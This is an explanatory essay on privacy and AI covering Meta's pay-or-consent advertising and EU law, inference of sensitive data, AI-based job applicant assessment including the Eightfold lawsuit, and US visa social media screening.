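Meta based a new offer on that phrase. From November 2023, Europeans could either consent to personalised advertising or pay €9.99 a month on the web (€12.99 on a phone) for a version without advertisements. This model became known as "pay or consent".

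One argument for making people choose between paying and being profiled is that Facebook costs money to run, and nobody has a right to use it for free. Many European newspapers offer readers a similar choice. But €120 a year is a lot to pay to avoid being profiled, and people with little money can hardly refuse profiling. Leaving Facebook is also hard for people whose families and local clubs organise everything there. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that large platforms offering only these two options would not obtain valid consent in most cases. It wanted them to consider adding a free option without advertising based on people's behaviour.

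The European Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms. It requires them to ask for consent before combining personal data from different services, and to give people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025, the Commission decided that Meta's subscription without advertisements did not meet that requirement, and fined the company €200 million for the period from March to November 2024.

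The period ended there because Meta changed its offer in November 2024. It cut the subscription to €5.99 on the web and added a free version with less personalised advertising, based mainly on what someone views in the current session and on basic details such as age and location. Some of these advertisements can't be skipped straight away, which makes refusing fuller personalisation slightly unpleasant.

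After further pressure from the Commission, Meta agreed in December 2025 to give EU users a clearer choice from January 2026. They could share all their data and see fully personalised advertising, or share less and see advertising with limited personalisation. The Commission said it would check how this worked in practice. In Britain, by contrast, the data protection regulator welcomed a lower-priced version of pay or consent in 2025.

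In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies can have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and operate AI, provided that people can object. In those cases, people would have to opt out instead of being asked to opt in. The proposal would leave the Digital Markets Act's separate consent requirement in place. It is part of the Digital Omnibus, which the EU was still negotiating in late 2026, so the existing test for consent still applied.

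### Why sensitive topics are hard to exclude

Meta's list of excluded topics resembles the GDPR's special categories. Neither list includes debt, divorce or domestic violence, which many people would hide more carefully than trade union membership, which both lists include. Even a perfect list would not fully protect people, because they also reveal information about excluded topics while discussing permitted ones.

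Suppose Nadia's treatment is chemotherapy and she never mentions it to Meta AI. Over a few weeks she asks for bland recipes, soft headscarves and advice on eyebrow pencils. These are questions about food, clothes and make-up. In this invented example, 1 user in 200 is having chemotherapy, and each of the topics is ten times as common among those users as among everyone else. The odds that someone who asks about all three is having chemotherapy are

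(1 ÷ 199) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 5

or about five to one, a probability of 83%. After only one of the questions, it would be about 5%. The calculation assumes that the topics are otherwise unrelated. In reality they overlap, since people who ask about eyebrow pencils may also be more interested in headscarves, so the true figure would be lower.

Advertising software, like X's feed, can act on such a pattern without a category called "cancer", for example by showing Nadia adverts for wigs. A filter that removes conversations about health would have nothing to remove. Such a filter also has to detect which conversations are about health, so the company has to analyse everyone's conversations for the topics it has promised not to use.

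Pistilli and Trevelin give the best-known example of such an inference. The American retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented products, vitamins and cotton balls, and sent them advertisements for baby products. A father complained that his teenage daughter was receiving them, and later learned that she was pregnant. The anecdote shows how an advertisement can reveal something to other people that the customer hadn't told them. It can't show how often Target was right, and some families must have received the advertisements by mistake.

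The Court of Justice has applied the stricter rules for special-category data to information that reveals sensitive facts only by inference. In August 2022 it considered a Lithuanian law that put declarations of interests online, including the name of the person's partner. It held that the stricter rules applied because readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name. In October 2024 it held that orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for somebody else.

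The 2023 ruling on Meta went furthest, holding that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. They would still apply if software wrongly concluded from the headscarves that Nadia was a Muslim. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the stricter rules cover the whole collection. A log of someone's conversations with a chatbot is very likely to contain both, so in Europe Meta would need explicit consent or another exception to collect it, even if it filtered out the sensitive parts when choosing advertisements.

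This approach has no clear limit, because the Court has not said how likely an inference must be. Almost anything can hint at someone's health or religion, including the glass of water in Nadia's holiday photograph. If nearly all data is special, companies and regulators can't treat the worst cases differently from the trivial ones. A leaked draft of the Commission's 2025 proposal would have limited the stricter rules to data that directly reveals something sensitive, which would have excluded most of what advertisers infer. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal.

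### Does consent fail for AI?

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that better consent forms would not solve the problem. They describe three ways consent fails for AI.

The first is scope, because people can't know what they are agreeing to. A voice actor may agree to make recordings for audiobooks, and a model trained on them could then produce hate speech or financial advice in the same voice. The same applies to inferences. Nadia can understand that Meta will use her questions to choose advertisements, but she can't foresee what an interest in eyebrow pencils will reveal about her.

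One objection is that consent has never required people to foresee everything. A patient can agree to an operation without knowing exactly how it will go, as long as the surgeon explains the main risks. Meta could similarly warn people that harmless questions, taken together, may reveal an illness. The warning would be honest but vague, because the company can't list in advance the correlations its software will find.

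The second problem is that a model trained on people's data is still influenced by it after they withdraw consent, and removing that influence may require retraining the model. Researchers have developed "machine unlearning" to remove particular data without retraining the whole model. One method trains separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data, so that only the part trained on the removed data needs retraining. Pistilli and Trevelin consider such methods promising but expensive at scale, and note that they can't retract what a model has already produced.

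This argument is much stronger for training than for advertising. If Nadia could withdraw her consent, Meta could immediately stop using her conversations to choose her advertisements and delete the interests it had inferred. But Meta's revised policies also allow it to use people's conversations to develop its AI, and the problem would remain for that use. This is a good reason to ask for consent to the two uses separately.

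Pistilli and Trevelin call the third problem the "autonomy trap". Consent is supposed to express people's freedom to decide for themselves, yet agreeing to data collection can reduce that freedom later. If someone shares their financial history, a lender may use it to put them in a high-risk group and refuse them a loan. A platform that people allow to learn from their behaviour may reinforce some parts of their identity and suppress others.

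People can consent to choices that limit their later ones, such as taking out a mortgage, but the borrower knows the monthly payment before signing. The autonomy trap is serious when people can't see the limits they are accepting or can't get out of them afterwards. This applies more to a hidden credit score than to advertisements for boots. The chapter relies on examples and doesn't measure how often people lose options in this way.

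### Repairing consent or banning some uses

Pistilli and Trevelin would keep consent but move most of the work from users to companies, which should protect privacy by default and ask for permission less often. People who face requests all day stop reading them, a problem known as consent fatigue. They cite Apple's HealthKit as an example of consent done well, because it lets people decide which health data an app may have and for what purpose.

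They also take up the researcher Catherine Flick's suggestion that consent should mean waiving a normal expectation. A shop needn't ask before using a customer's address to deliver a parcel, because most people expect it to. But a company would have to ask when it wanted to use someone's chatbot question about side effects to sell them something, since most people don't expect that. People would get fewer requests, each about something that matters. The 36 groups want much the same for adults, who would have to opt in before Meta could use their conversations for advertising.

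The groups want a ban for children and teenagers, because minors are less able to judge what they are giving away and parents can hardly supervise every conversation. The EU's Digital Services Act already bans online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, and from showing anyone advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. Both bans apply even if the user consents.

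A ban is also the better answer where people can't know what is happening. Senator Markey's office published a letter warning that companies could disguise advertisements as part of a chatbot's conversation, or pay to have a model trained more heavily on material about their products. People can't refuse an advertisement they don't recognise as one. OpenAI's rules already exclude this, but OpenAI can change them.

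Bans also have drawbacks. A rule against using health data would stop an adult with a rare disease from choosing to see advertisements for clinical trials. A ban on sensitive topics also has the same weakness as Meta's list, because software can infer those topics from permitted ones. Protecting minors requires finding out who they are. To do this, OpenAI profiles adults as well, estimating users' ages partly from when they use ChatGPT and what they talk about.

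A ban on using data from AI conversations would be easier to enforce than a ban on using data about sensitive topics such as health. A regulator can check whether conversations reach the advertising system, but would struggle to check whether any of millions of correlations act as a proxy for an illness. Meta's promise about Muse suggests that the company can keep conversations out of that system. For Meta AI, the main drawbacks of a ban would be lost revenue and less relevant advertisements. Opt-in consent for adults would be a reasonable compromise, provided that people who refuse can keep using the chatbot.

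### Who chooses when the platform sets the default?

An opt-in rule depends on people making a choice, and most leave settings unchanged. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) measured this for a different kind of permission. Under EU copyright law, website owners can refuse to let companies train AI on their content, usually by adding a line to a file called robots.txt. Many owners never write that file because the company that hosts their site or online shop does it for them.

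Lawenda examined about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Depending on the country, between 0.7% and 3.8% of the listed sites refused AI training. Lawenda then compared the sites' files with the standard ones that hosting companies provide, to find out who had made the decision.

When a company refused AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves. In the Czech Republic, the default of one e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of refusals. Without it, about 0.8% of sites would have refused instead of 3.8%. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent" because the platform sends the signal on behalf of its customers.

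The customers of different companies may differ in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap. The study also doesn't show what the owners wanted. Those who never switched the refusal on may not have known about it or cared, or may have hoped that AI assistants would recommend their shops. Their inaction is poor evidence of what they wanted, and the same is true of Meta's users who kept chatting after receiving an email.

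This pattern may not carry over, because advertising differs from AI training and people's conversations differ from shop websites. If it did, an opt-in setting would cover very few conversations and an opt-out setting would cover most of them, even if people's opinions were the same, so the company would largely decide the result by choosing the default. OpenAI's European prompt reduces this problem by making people answer, as Cloudflare does when it asks owners of new websites whether to block AI crawlers. People's answers still depend on how the question is worded and how easy it is to say no.

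Under the GDPR, a setting that is on by default can't count as consent, so someone who leaves the setting alone hasn't agreed, whether it is on or off. This protects people who do nothing, but companies can respond by asking repeatedly until people agree.

The Commission's 2025 proposal would let people set their preference once, in a browser that passes it on to websites automatically. That would spare them many consent requests, but somebody has to choose the browser's initial setting. Chrome, the most widely used browser, belongs to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising.

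## Job applicants assessed by AI

Employers use AI to screen résumés, score video interviews and match applicants' personalities to a company's culture, as Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*. Some of these systems use what applicants say about themselves when applying, while others use data that applicants left elsewhere, perhaps years earlier and for a different audience.

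### Describing oneself to an AI

In 12 studies with 13,342 participants, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025, *AI assessment changes human behavior*) found that people presented themselves as more analytical, and played down intuition and emotion, when they expected AI rather than a human to assess them. The researchers call this the AI assessment effect.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and told the rest that a person would. Participants then rated analytical statements, such as "I would figure things out logically", and intuitive ones, such as "I would go by what felt good to me", on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI rated the analytical statements higher on average (6.00, compared with 5.59) and the intuitive statements lower (4.20, compared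 with 4.82).

Four other experiments had modest real stakes. In the first, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the ranking would decide whether they could join a pool of research participants. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they fill the top four places, 26 if they fill the bottom four and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a difference equivalent to moving one analytical attribute up two places.

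For each result, the table shows roughly how often a randomly chosen person who expected to be assessed by an AI would give a more analytical self-description than a randomly chosen person who expected a human assessor. If this expectation had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

| What participants did | Participants | More analytical for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for an event-planning job | 278 | 57% |
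| Imagined applying to a college | 513 | 62% |
| Imagined applying for a job | 1,166 | 58% |
| Imagined being assessed, on two occasions | 1,138 | 57% |
| Ranked attributes to join a research pool (four experiments) | 1,789 to 2,370 in each | 54% to 59% |

The other four studies, replications with 1,424 people, also appear to have used imagined applications. If so, seven of the 12 studies used them, and only one involved people seeking an ordinary job.

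For that study, researchers advertised two jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, that differed only in whether an AI or a human would assess the applications. Freelancers rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and averaged 4.41 for the AI and 4.02 for the human. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. They also asked applicants to "convince" the AI or the recruiter, which few employers would do. The effect seems to be real but fairly small, and nobody knows how large it is when someone badly needs the job.

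### What applicants think AI wants

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that AI values analytical qualities above intuition. In the college study, participants rated how strongly the assessor would favour analytical attributes, averaging 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Those who held the belief more strongly also described themselves as more analytical. This is only a correlation, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they tried to change the belief.

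In one experiment, researchers asked some participants to consider whether the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, and to write down reasons. These participants then ranked their attributes much as people did for a human assessor. In the other, the researchers told some participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions, and asked them why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition. This group presented itself as slightly less analytical than the group with a human assessor, so the effect reversed.

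This is good evidence that beliefs matter, but many people quit when they reached the writing task. In the first experiment, more than a fifth of the group asked to reconsider dropped out, compared with about 3% of the others. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in the subject, which makes the groups harder to compare.

Having a person make the final decision also weakened the effect but did not remove it. The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect depended on people's knowledge of AI, their attitude to AI or how often they used it. The effect was clearer among people under about 62, but the researchers tested so many characteristics that this result could be a coincidence.

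Applicants may well be wrong about which qualities the software scores highly. An employer can choose to look for warmth, and AI can analyse the emotional tone of an answer. For example, someone applying to be a counsellor might hide their intuition from the software, even though it may be the quality the employer most wants.

### When applicants know what a score rewards

People also polish their self-descriptions for human assessors. In one of the hypothetical studies, the group that nobody was going to assess averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for the group with a human assessor and 5.85 for the group with an AI assessor. The shift was therefore more than twice as large for the AI as for the human. Goergen and colleagues treat the answers of the group without an assessor as an approximation of the truth, though people may flatter themselves in an anonymous survey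 too.

Some participants in this study described themselves twice, once for an AI assessor and once for a human. If an employer accepted only people who scored at least 6, Goergen and colleagues calculate that 27% would be selected by the AI but not by the human. That figure probably overstates the effect, because some people would have reached 6 in only one of two sittings anyway, and others presumably passed only with the human assessor.

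Employers also tend to put all applicants through the same process. If everyone exaggerated by half a point, their order wouldn't change and the employer could simply raise the bar. The order changes when some people exaggerate more than others:

score = true trait + exaggeration

Suppose Nadia's true score is 5.8 and she answers honestly. Another applicant's true score is 5.3, but he has read an article about beating hiring software and shapes his answers to raise his score by 0.9. He gets the interview with a 6.2, but the scores now partly measure how well applicants guessed which answers would score highly.

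How much this matters depends on how widely the exaggeration varies. If it is unrelated to the trait, the correlation between the score and the trait is

r = 1 ÷ √(1 + k²)

where k is the spread (standard deviation) of the exaggeration divided by the spread of the trait. If exaggeration varies half as much as the trait, the correlation is still .89. If it varies just as much, the correlation falls to .71. Psychologists would say that the score has lost validity, meaning that it no longer measures well what it is supposed to measure. Goergen and colleagues cite research linking this kind of faking to worse job performance, but they didn't measure performance themselves, so their experiments can't show how much validity AI assessments lose.

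Participants in the first ranking experiment shifted towards analytical attributes regardless of how analytical they thought the position was, so they seem to have been adapting to a stereotype of AI rather than to the job. This weakens the argument an employer might make that working out what an assessor wants is a useful skill, for instance in sales. Applicants have a stronger motive to mislead than the music listeners who pressed Like to train a recommender, because those listeners mostly wanted the software to profile them accurately.

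### Personality from a LinkedIn photograph

One approach to assessing applicants is to use data they can't easily adjust, such as their faces. Guenzel and colleagues quote the recruitment software company HireVue as saying that its video assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality. HireVue announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces, but researchers have continued to study this approach.

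Guenzel and colleagues used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits of 96,000 MBA graduates from their LinkedIn photographs. The estimates, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools and their pay, seniority, choice of industry and career progression. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that the estimates predicted careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did, and were only weakly related to test scores. Graduates tended to work in occupations that valued their estimated traits, and those who did earned more.

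None of these graduates took a personality test for the study, so the results don't show that the software was right about them. The software came from a 2020 paper that reported an average correlation of .24 between the software's estimates and people's own questionnaire answers, a little lower than the figure for language models' estimates from Facebook posts. According to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*, critics list that paper among about two dozen they call "ML-laundered" (ML stands for machine learning).

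Faces give a weak measure of personality, but that measure predicts careers well. As a possible explanation, Guenzel and Kogan suggest several links between faces and personality in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary*. Genes and hormones can influence both, and how others perceive someone can reinforce certain traits.

A serious objection to judging applicants by their faces is that a face may predict how people get treated, whatever they are like. Suppose managers find a certain kind of face trustworthy and give people who have it better projects. Those people will earn more even if they are no more reliable than anyone else, and software that uses the same features will predict their success. An employer who hires on that basis will repeat the managers' prejudice. Race also predicts pay, partly because of discrimination, and employers are not allowed to select people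 by it.

Pay and promotion can't show whether the estimates are valid, because both depend on what other people think of someone. A better test would compare the estimates with a measure of work that doesn't depend on appearance, such as the number of errors in an accountant's books. A photograph can also reveal age, weight and whether someone could afford a professional photographer. Successful people may simply have better pictures. If employers started scoring faces, applicants would retouch their photographs or generate new ones with AI, so this measure would lose validity too.

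### The lawsuit against Eightfold AI

Hiring software may also draw on much more of a person's digital footprint. Eightfold AI, a Californian company whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal, scores applicants for employers. On 20 January 2026 two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it on behalf of applicants generally. They allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) that Eightfold gathers information from social media profiles, location data, internet and device activity and cookies, and uses it to profile people who may never have heard of the company.

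Kistler and Bhaumik have stronger evidence for some of these sources than for others. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy to support their claim that the company takes professional data from LinkedIn and from GitHub and Stack Overflow, two websites for programmers. The policy also mentions inferences about people's behaviour, attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. But Kistler and Bhaumik allege only "upon information and belief" that location data and cookies contributed to the assessment of Kistler, meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it.

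Eightfold produces a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of half a point. Kistler and Bhaumik describe the process using a post by one of the company's engineers:

1. A language model compares the job description with the applicant's profile, much as X compares a post with a user's history. It can recognise that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may do similar work.
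2. The software calculates more specific features, such as how many of the required skills the applicant has, how their job titles have progressed, and how closely they resemble people who have done well in the job.
3. A model combines these features into a score, using what it has learned from tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

The company says it ranks applicants by "likelihood of success", but the outcomes it advertises as training data include who got interviews, offers and jobs. To that extent, the score predicts whom employers would have chosen in the past, not who would do the work well. If those employers wrongly passed over a certain kind of applicant, the score may repeat the mistake, as the photo estimates could.

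Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied to PayPal for senior product manager jobs through web addresses containing "eightfold.ai". She didn't get an interview. She has never seen a score, so she can't tell whether it was low, contained a mistake or had anything to do with the rejection.

The legal claim doesn't require her to know. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 covers more than credit. It also applies to reports on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that help an employer decide whether to hire them. Congress passed it after hearing about companies that kept files on millions of people's drinking and adultery, largely from conversations with neighbours. If the Match Score is part of such a "consumer report", applicants have a right to:

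- a separate notice, and the chance to refuse permission, before the employer obtains the report
- a copy of the report before the employer rejects them because of it
- see the information about them, including its sources, and dispute errors

Eightfold moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't apply to software that analyses information applicants provide, for employers' internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026).

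The two sides therefore disagree about both the facts and the law. Eightfold looks more like a supplier of office software if it scores people using only their applications and the employer's records, and more like a background-check company if it adds data from elsewhere. It might also say that it uses outside data to train its model, not to investigate anyone. In 2024, guidance from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggested that even collecting people's data to train a scoring algorithm could bring a company under the Act, but the agency later withdrew it (Rumage, 2026, *These Job Seekers Say AI Unfairly Blocked Them From Work*).

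TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that whoever controls the decision should be responsible for it, and that legislators should write new rules instead of asking courts to stretch old ones. That would be fair to software companies, and the employer makes the final choice. But an employer can't explain a score to Kistler if it doesn't know how the supplier produced it.

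The case has moved from California state court to federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described it as undecided on 1 October, and there appears to have been no ruling on the motion to dismiss since. Mills contrasts it with a suit against another software company, Workday, in which applicants allege discrimination based on race, age and disability. Kistler and Bhaumik need to show only that applicants had no proper chance to see and correct Eightfold's scores, not that the scores are biased or wrong.

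### Disclosure against validity

Laws increasingly require employers to tell applicants when they use AI. New York City requires employers to give ten business days' notice before using an AI hiring tool and to have the tool independently audited for bias every year. According to Mills, state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and the city began issuing real fines only in 2026.

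Such notices could themselves change how applicants behave, since telling people about the AI is what triggered the shift in Goergen and colleagues' experiments. But applicants guess even when they aren't told, which weakens any argument from employers that secrecy gives more honest answers and therefore fairer decisions. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken game-based recruitment tests by Equalture, a company that hadn't told them who or what would assess them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those with stronger suspicions reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more (r = .12). Secrecy also favours applicants who can pay for coaching or know someone at the company, and it leaves people in Kistler's position with nothing to dispute.

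Telling applicants only that "AI will assess you" may be the worst compromise, because they then fall back on a stereotype. The experiments on beliefs suggest that telling them which qualities the assessment covers could correct this stereotype, and Goergen and colleagues recommend that employers address such beliefs. Applicants would also learn which qualities to exaggerate, but they would all have the same information, and a counsellor, for example, would no longer hide their intuition by mistake.

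The conflict is greatest for self-descriptions, which people can easily change. It largely disappears if employers test applicants on the work itself. An applicant who learns that a test rewards accurate translation can score well only by translating accurately or by having an AI do it, so the employer may need to supervise the test.

Letting applicants check the facts about them does little harm to validity either. If the software has the wrong employment dates for Nadia, or has linked her to another Nadia's GitHub account, correcting the error makes her score more accurate. She can do that without knowing the formula, so the employer can keep the exact weights private and still show her the data, as the FCRA would require if it applies.

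Disclosing the sources has a drawback, because people would start preparing for the score long before they applied for a job. A programmer who knows that employers' software checks GitHub may publish code there every weekend just to look committed. Another, who spends weekends looking after a parent, would seem less committed by comparison.

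## Visa applicants told to make their profiles public

The US State Department instructs many visa applicants to set all their social media profiles to "public", so that officials can read what only friends could see before.

### Who has to open their profiles

Since 2019, most visa applicants have had to list the account names they used on certain platforms over the previous five years. Officials could use these names to find accounts, but could not see private posts. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which defends the government against three labour unions, describes how the rules tightened in 2025. In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told consulates to refer certain student and exchange visitor applicants for a mandatory social media check. On 30 May, the State Department told officers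 to ask applicants connected with Harvard University to make their posts public, and on 18 June it extended this to all student and exchange visitor applicants.

The State Department has since added other groups, according to its *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting* (2025) and *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026), and Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026).

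| Start of online review | Applicants added |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | All students and exchange visitors |
| 15 December 2025 | Skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families |
| 30 March 2026 | Fiancés of US citizens, religious workers and others |
| 1 October 2026 | Foreign journalists, and professionals covered by the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, with their families |

By late 2026 the list also included diplomats' domestic workers and the victims and witnesses of certain crimes. Ordinary tourist and business visas weren't on it, though the department says it uses all available information when it screens applicants.

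Citizens of 42 countries don't need a visa for a short visit to the US, only an online permit called an ESTA. In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced that it would make these travellers list their social media from the past five years. It also wanted ten years of email addresses, details of family members and, "when feasible", DNA. *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) reports that the social media question was still optional on 3 December 2026. CBP had not published the second public notice that the process normally requires.

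CBP announced a similar requirement in 2021 and dropped it in 2023 after a review by the White House budget office. It may scale back its current plan too. El Litoral's *Estados Unidos revisa exigencias digitales* (2026) reported in May that the government was reconsidering the plan amid fears for tourism and investment. The same month, a CBP official described a version in which the amount a traveller must disclose would depend on their other answers.

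### Public to everyone

People usually guard against context collapse with privacy settings, which the State Department has told visa applicants to switch off. This opens their profiles to anyone with an internet connection, because a platform's "public" setting can't be limited to consular officers.

Suppose Nadia applies for a visa to spend a year at an American university, and only her friends can see her account. To comply, she has to make it public, so her manager, former boyfriends and any company that copies public profiles can see her holiday photographs. Her aunt's comment about her treatment becomes public too, unless Nadia has deleted it. Her friends' comments may also become visible, although her friends haven't applied for a visa. If an applicant comes from a dictatorship, their own government can see the account as well. The September 2026 list also covers visas for victims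 of human trafficking, who may have locked their accounts to hide from the people who exploited them.

If applicants accepted a State Department account as a temporary follower, officials could read these posts without the applicants making them public. The September notice doesn't offer that option or state when applicants may make their profiles private again.

Applicants must also list their account names, which removes the protection of a pseudonym. Software that links pseudonymous accounts to real people makes mistakes, but on a visa form the applicant supplies the link. The platforms listed on the form have included Reddit, so if Nadia's patients' forum were on Reddit, she would have to declare that she is "tomatoweather". Leaving the name out would be risky, because the government can refuse a visa to someone who conceals relevant facts.

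An applicant also cannot safely delete everything before she applies. The Harvard instructions told officers to consider whether having private accounts or no online presence affected an applicant's credibility. In Goffman's terms, an empty profile is an expression the applicant gives off, and the officer may take it as a sign of concealment. Yet some people have never used social media, and others left because it made them miserable.

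This gives applicants a good reason to keep a profile that looks regularly used and contains nothing controversial. People with something serious to hide have the strongest reason to prepare one, and they can start years in advance. The check therefore partly measures how well applicants have prepared, as personality tests for jobs do.

### What is known about AI

In March 2025, Axios reported, citing State Department officials, that the department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas, and would cancel their visas, under an initiative called "Catch and Revoke". Most later claims about AI in visa screening refer back to this report, including those in the complaint in a case that Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) summarises.

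*Stop the Chill* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns on AI policy, cites a call for contracts that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) issued in 2025. ICE wanted AI to monitor social media "sentiment", meaning whether posts were positive, neutral or negative. The call is good evidence of what ICE wanted to buy, but not of what it bought or how it used it.

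The three unions go further, alleging that the government uses AI to monitor the posts of visa holders and permanent residents throughout the country for opinions it dislikes. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York replied in a brief that no such single programme exists, only separate agencies that "use different technologies for different purposes", but did not name those technologies. The U.S. Attorney also pointed out that surveillance technology had not brought to officials' attention the three permanent residents whose arrests or threatened deportation feature in the complaint. In the best-documented cases, people had drawn up the list of names. At a trial in 2025, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had taken most of the names of student protesters they investigated from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hatred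 of Israel or Jews.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which handles applications from people already in the country, reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. That is about 50 per working day, which a small team could do by hand. This is evidence against AI reading everything, but other agencies could be doing more, and a system that scanned millions of posts might record only the cases it passed to a human.

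### The argument over screening

The government's main argument is that nobody has a right to a visa. The State Department calls it "a privilege granted at the government's discretion" and treats every visa decision as a matter of national security. Social media posts can be relevant to that decision because they might show links to a terrorist group or reveal that a supposed student is coming to work. The March 2025 instructions told officers to use what they found as a reason to ask further questions, and reminded them that suspicion alone doesn't justify cancelling a visa. An officer with only a few minutes to assess an applicant could reasonably want more information than the form provides.

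There is little public evidence that reading posts helps to find dangerous people. Demands for social media screening grew after the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, because one of the killers had entered the country on a fiancée visa. But the FBI's director said that the couple had discussed jihad in private messages, which a public profile would not have shown. In 2017, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had no adequate way to measure whether its trials of social media screening were working. In 2021, the White House budget office rejected a plan to collect account names on more forms because the department had not shown that the names would be useful. Morrow (2026), in *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements*, argues that the public has a right to know why the government imposed such requirements.

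People planning violence are so rare among visa applicants that false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in predicting sexual orientation from Likes. If 100 of every million applicants are planning violence, and software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, more than 99% of the roughly 10,100 people it flags will be harmless. Officers could still use the list to decide whom to interview, but they would have to remember that a flag is only weak evidence against an applicant.

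Officials have misread harmless posts both with and without software. In 2012, officers in Los Angeles sent home a British tourist who had tweeted that he was going to "destroy America", which he said meant having a party. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Current language models would probably translate that post correctly and recognise the slang in the tweet, but they still can't determine whether a stranger means what he says.

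Other people's posts can also count against someone. In 2019 a Palestinian student on his way to Harvard said that an officer at Boston airport had refused him entry after questioning him about his friends' political posts, which he had not written or liked. Harvard helped him, and the government let him in days later, but less prominent universities may not be able to help a student in the same way.

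The most serious objection is that the screening punishes people for their opinions, which lawyers call viewpoint discrimination. The 2025 executive order behind much of the policy targets foreigners who plan attacks and also those who "espouse hateful ideology". USCIS announced in April 2025 that it would count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants. That September, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the State Department told consulates to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' remarks about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Bloomberg Law reports that the screening of H-1B applicants focused on people who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation and research on misinformation.

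A government can refuse entry to people who support violence without punishing mere criticism, but officials have to decide which is which, and different officials will decide differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives an example from the other side of politics, in which the US Postal Service used AI in 2021 to track right-wing accounts' posts about protests against lockdowns. The group wants Congress to ban all law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations.

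### In court

American courts give the government more freedom when it decides whether to let someone in than when it acts against people who already live in the country. In *Doc Society v. Blinken* (2023), two documentary film organisations challenged the requirement to list account names. They argued that it discouraged foreign film-makers from speaking freely online or applying for visas. The judge dismissed the case, holding that both claims failed because of the discretion that Congress and the president have over immigration. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, lists the case as concluded.

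Cases about people inside the United States have gone better for those who brought them. In 2025 William Young, a judge in Massachusetts, allowed university teachers to sue over the arrests of pro-Palestinian students and academics. After a trial, he ruled that September that officials had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A student newspaper and two foreign students brought *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where the judge refused the government's request to dismiss the case.

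In July 2026, a judge in Washington suspended a policy of denying or cancelling the visas of foreign researchers, fact-checkers and content moderators because of their work, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), which helped bring the case. The judge concluded in *CITR v Rubio* (2026) that the policy probably discriminates by viewpoint. The ruling is temporary and concerns the reasons for refusing visas, so officials can still read applicants' profiles.

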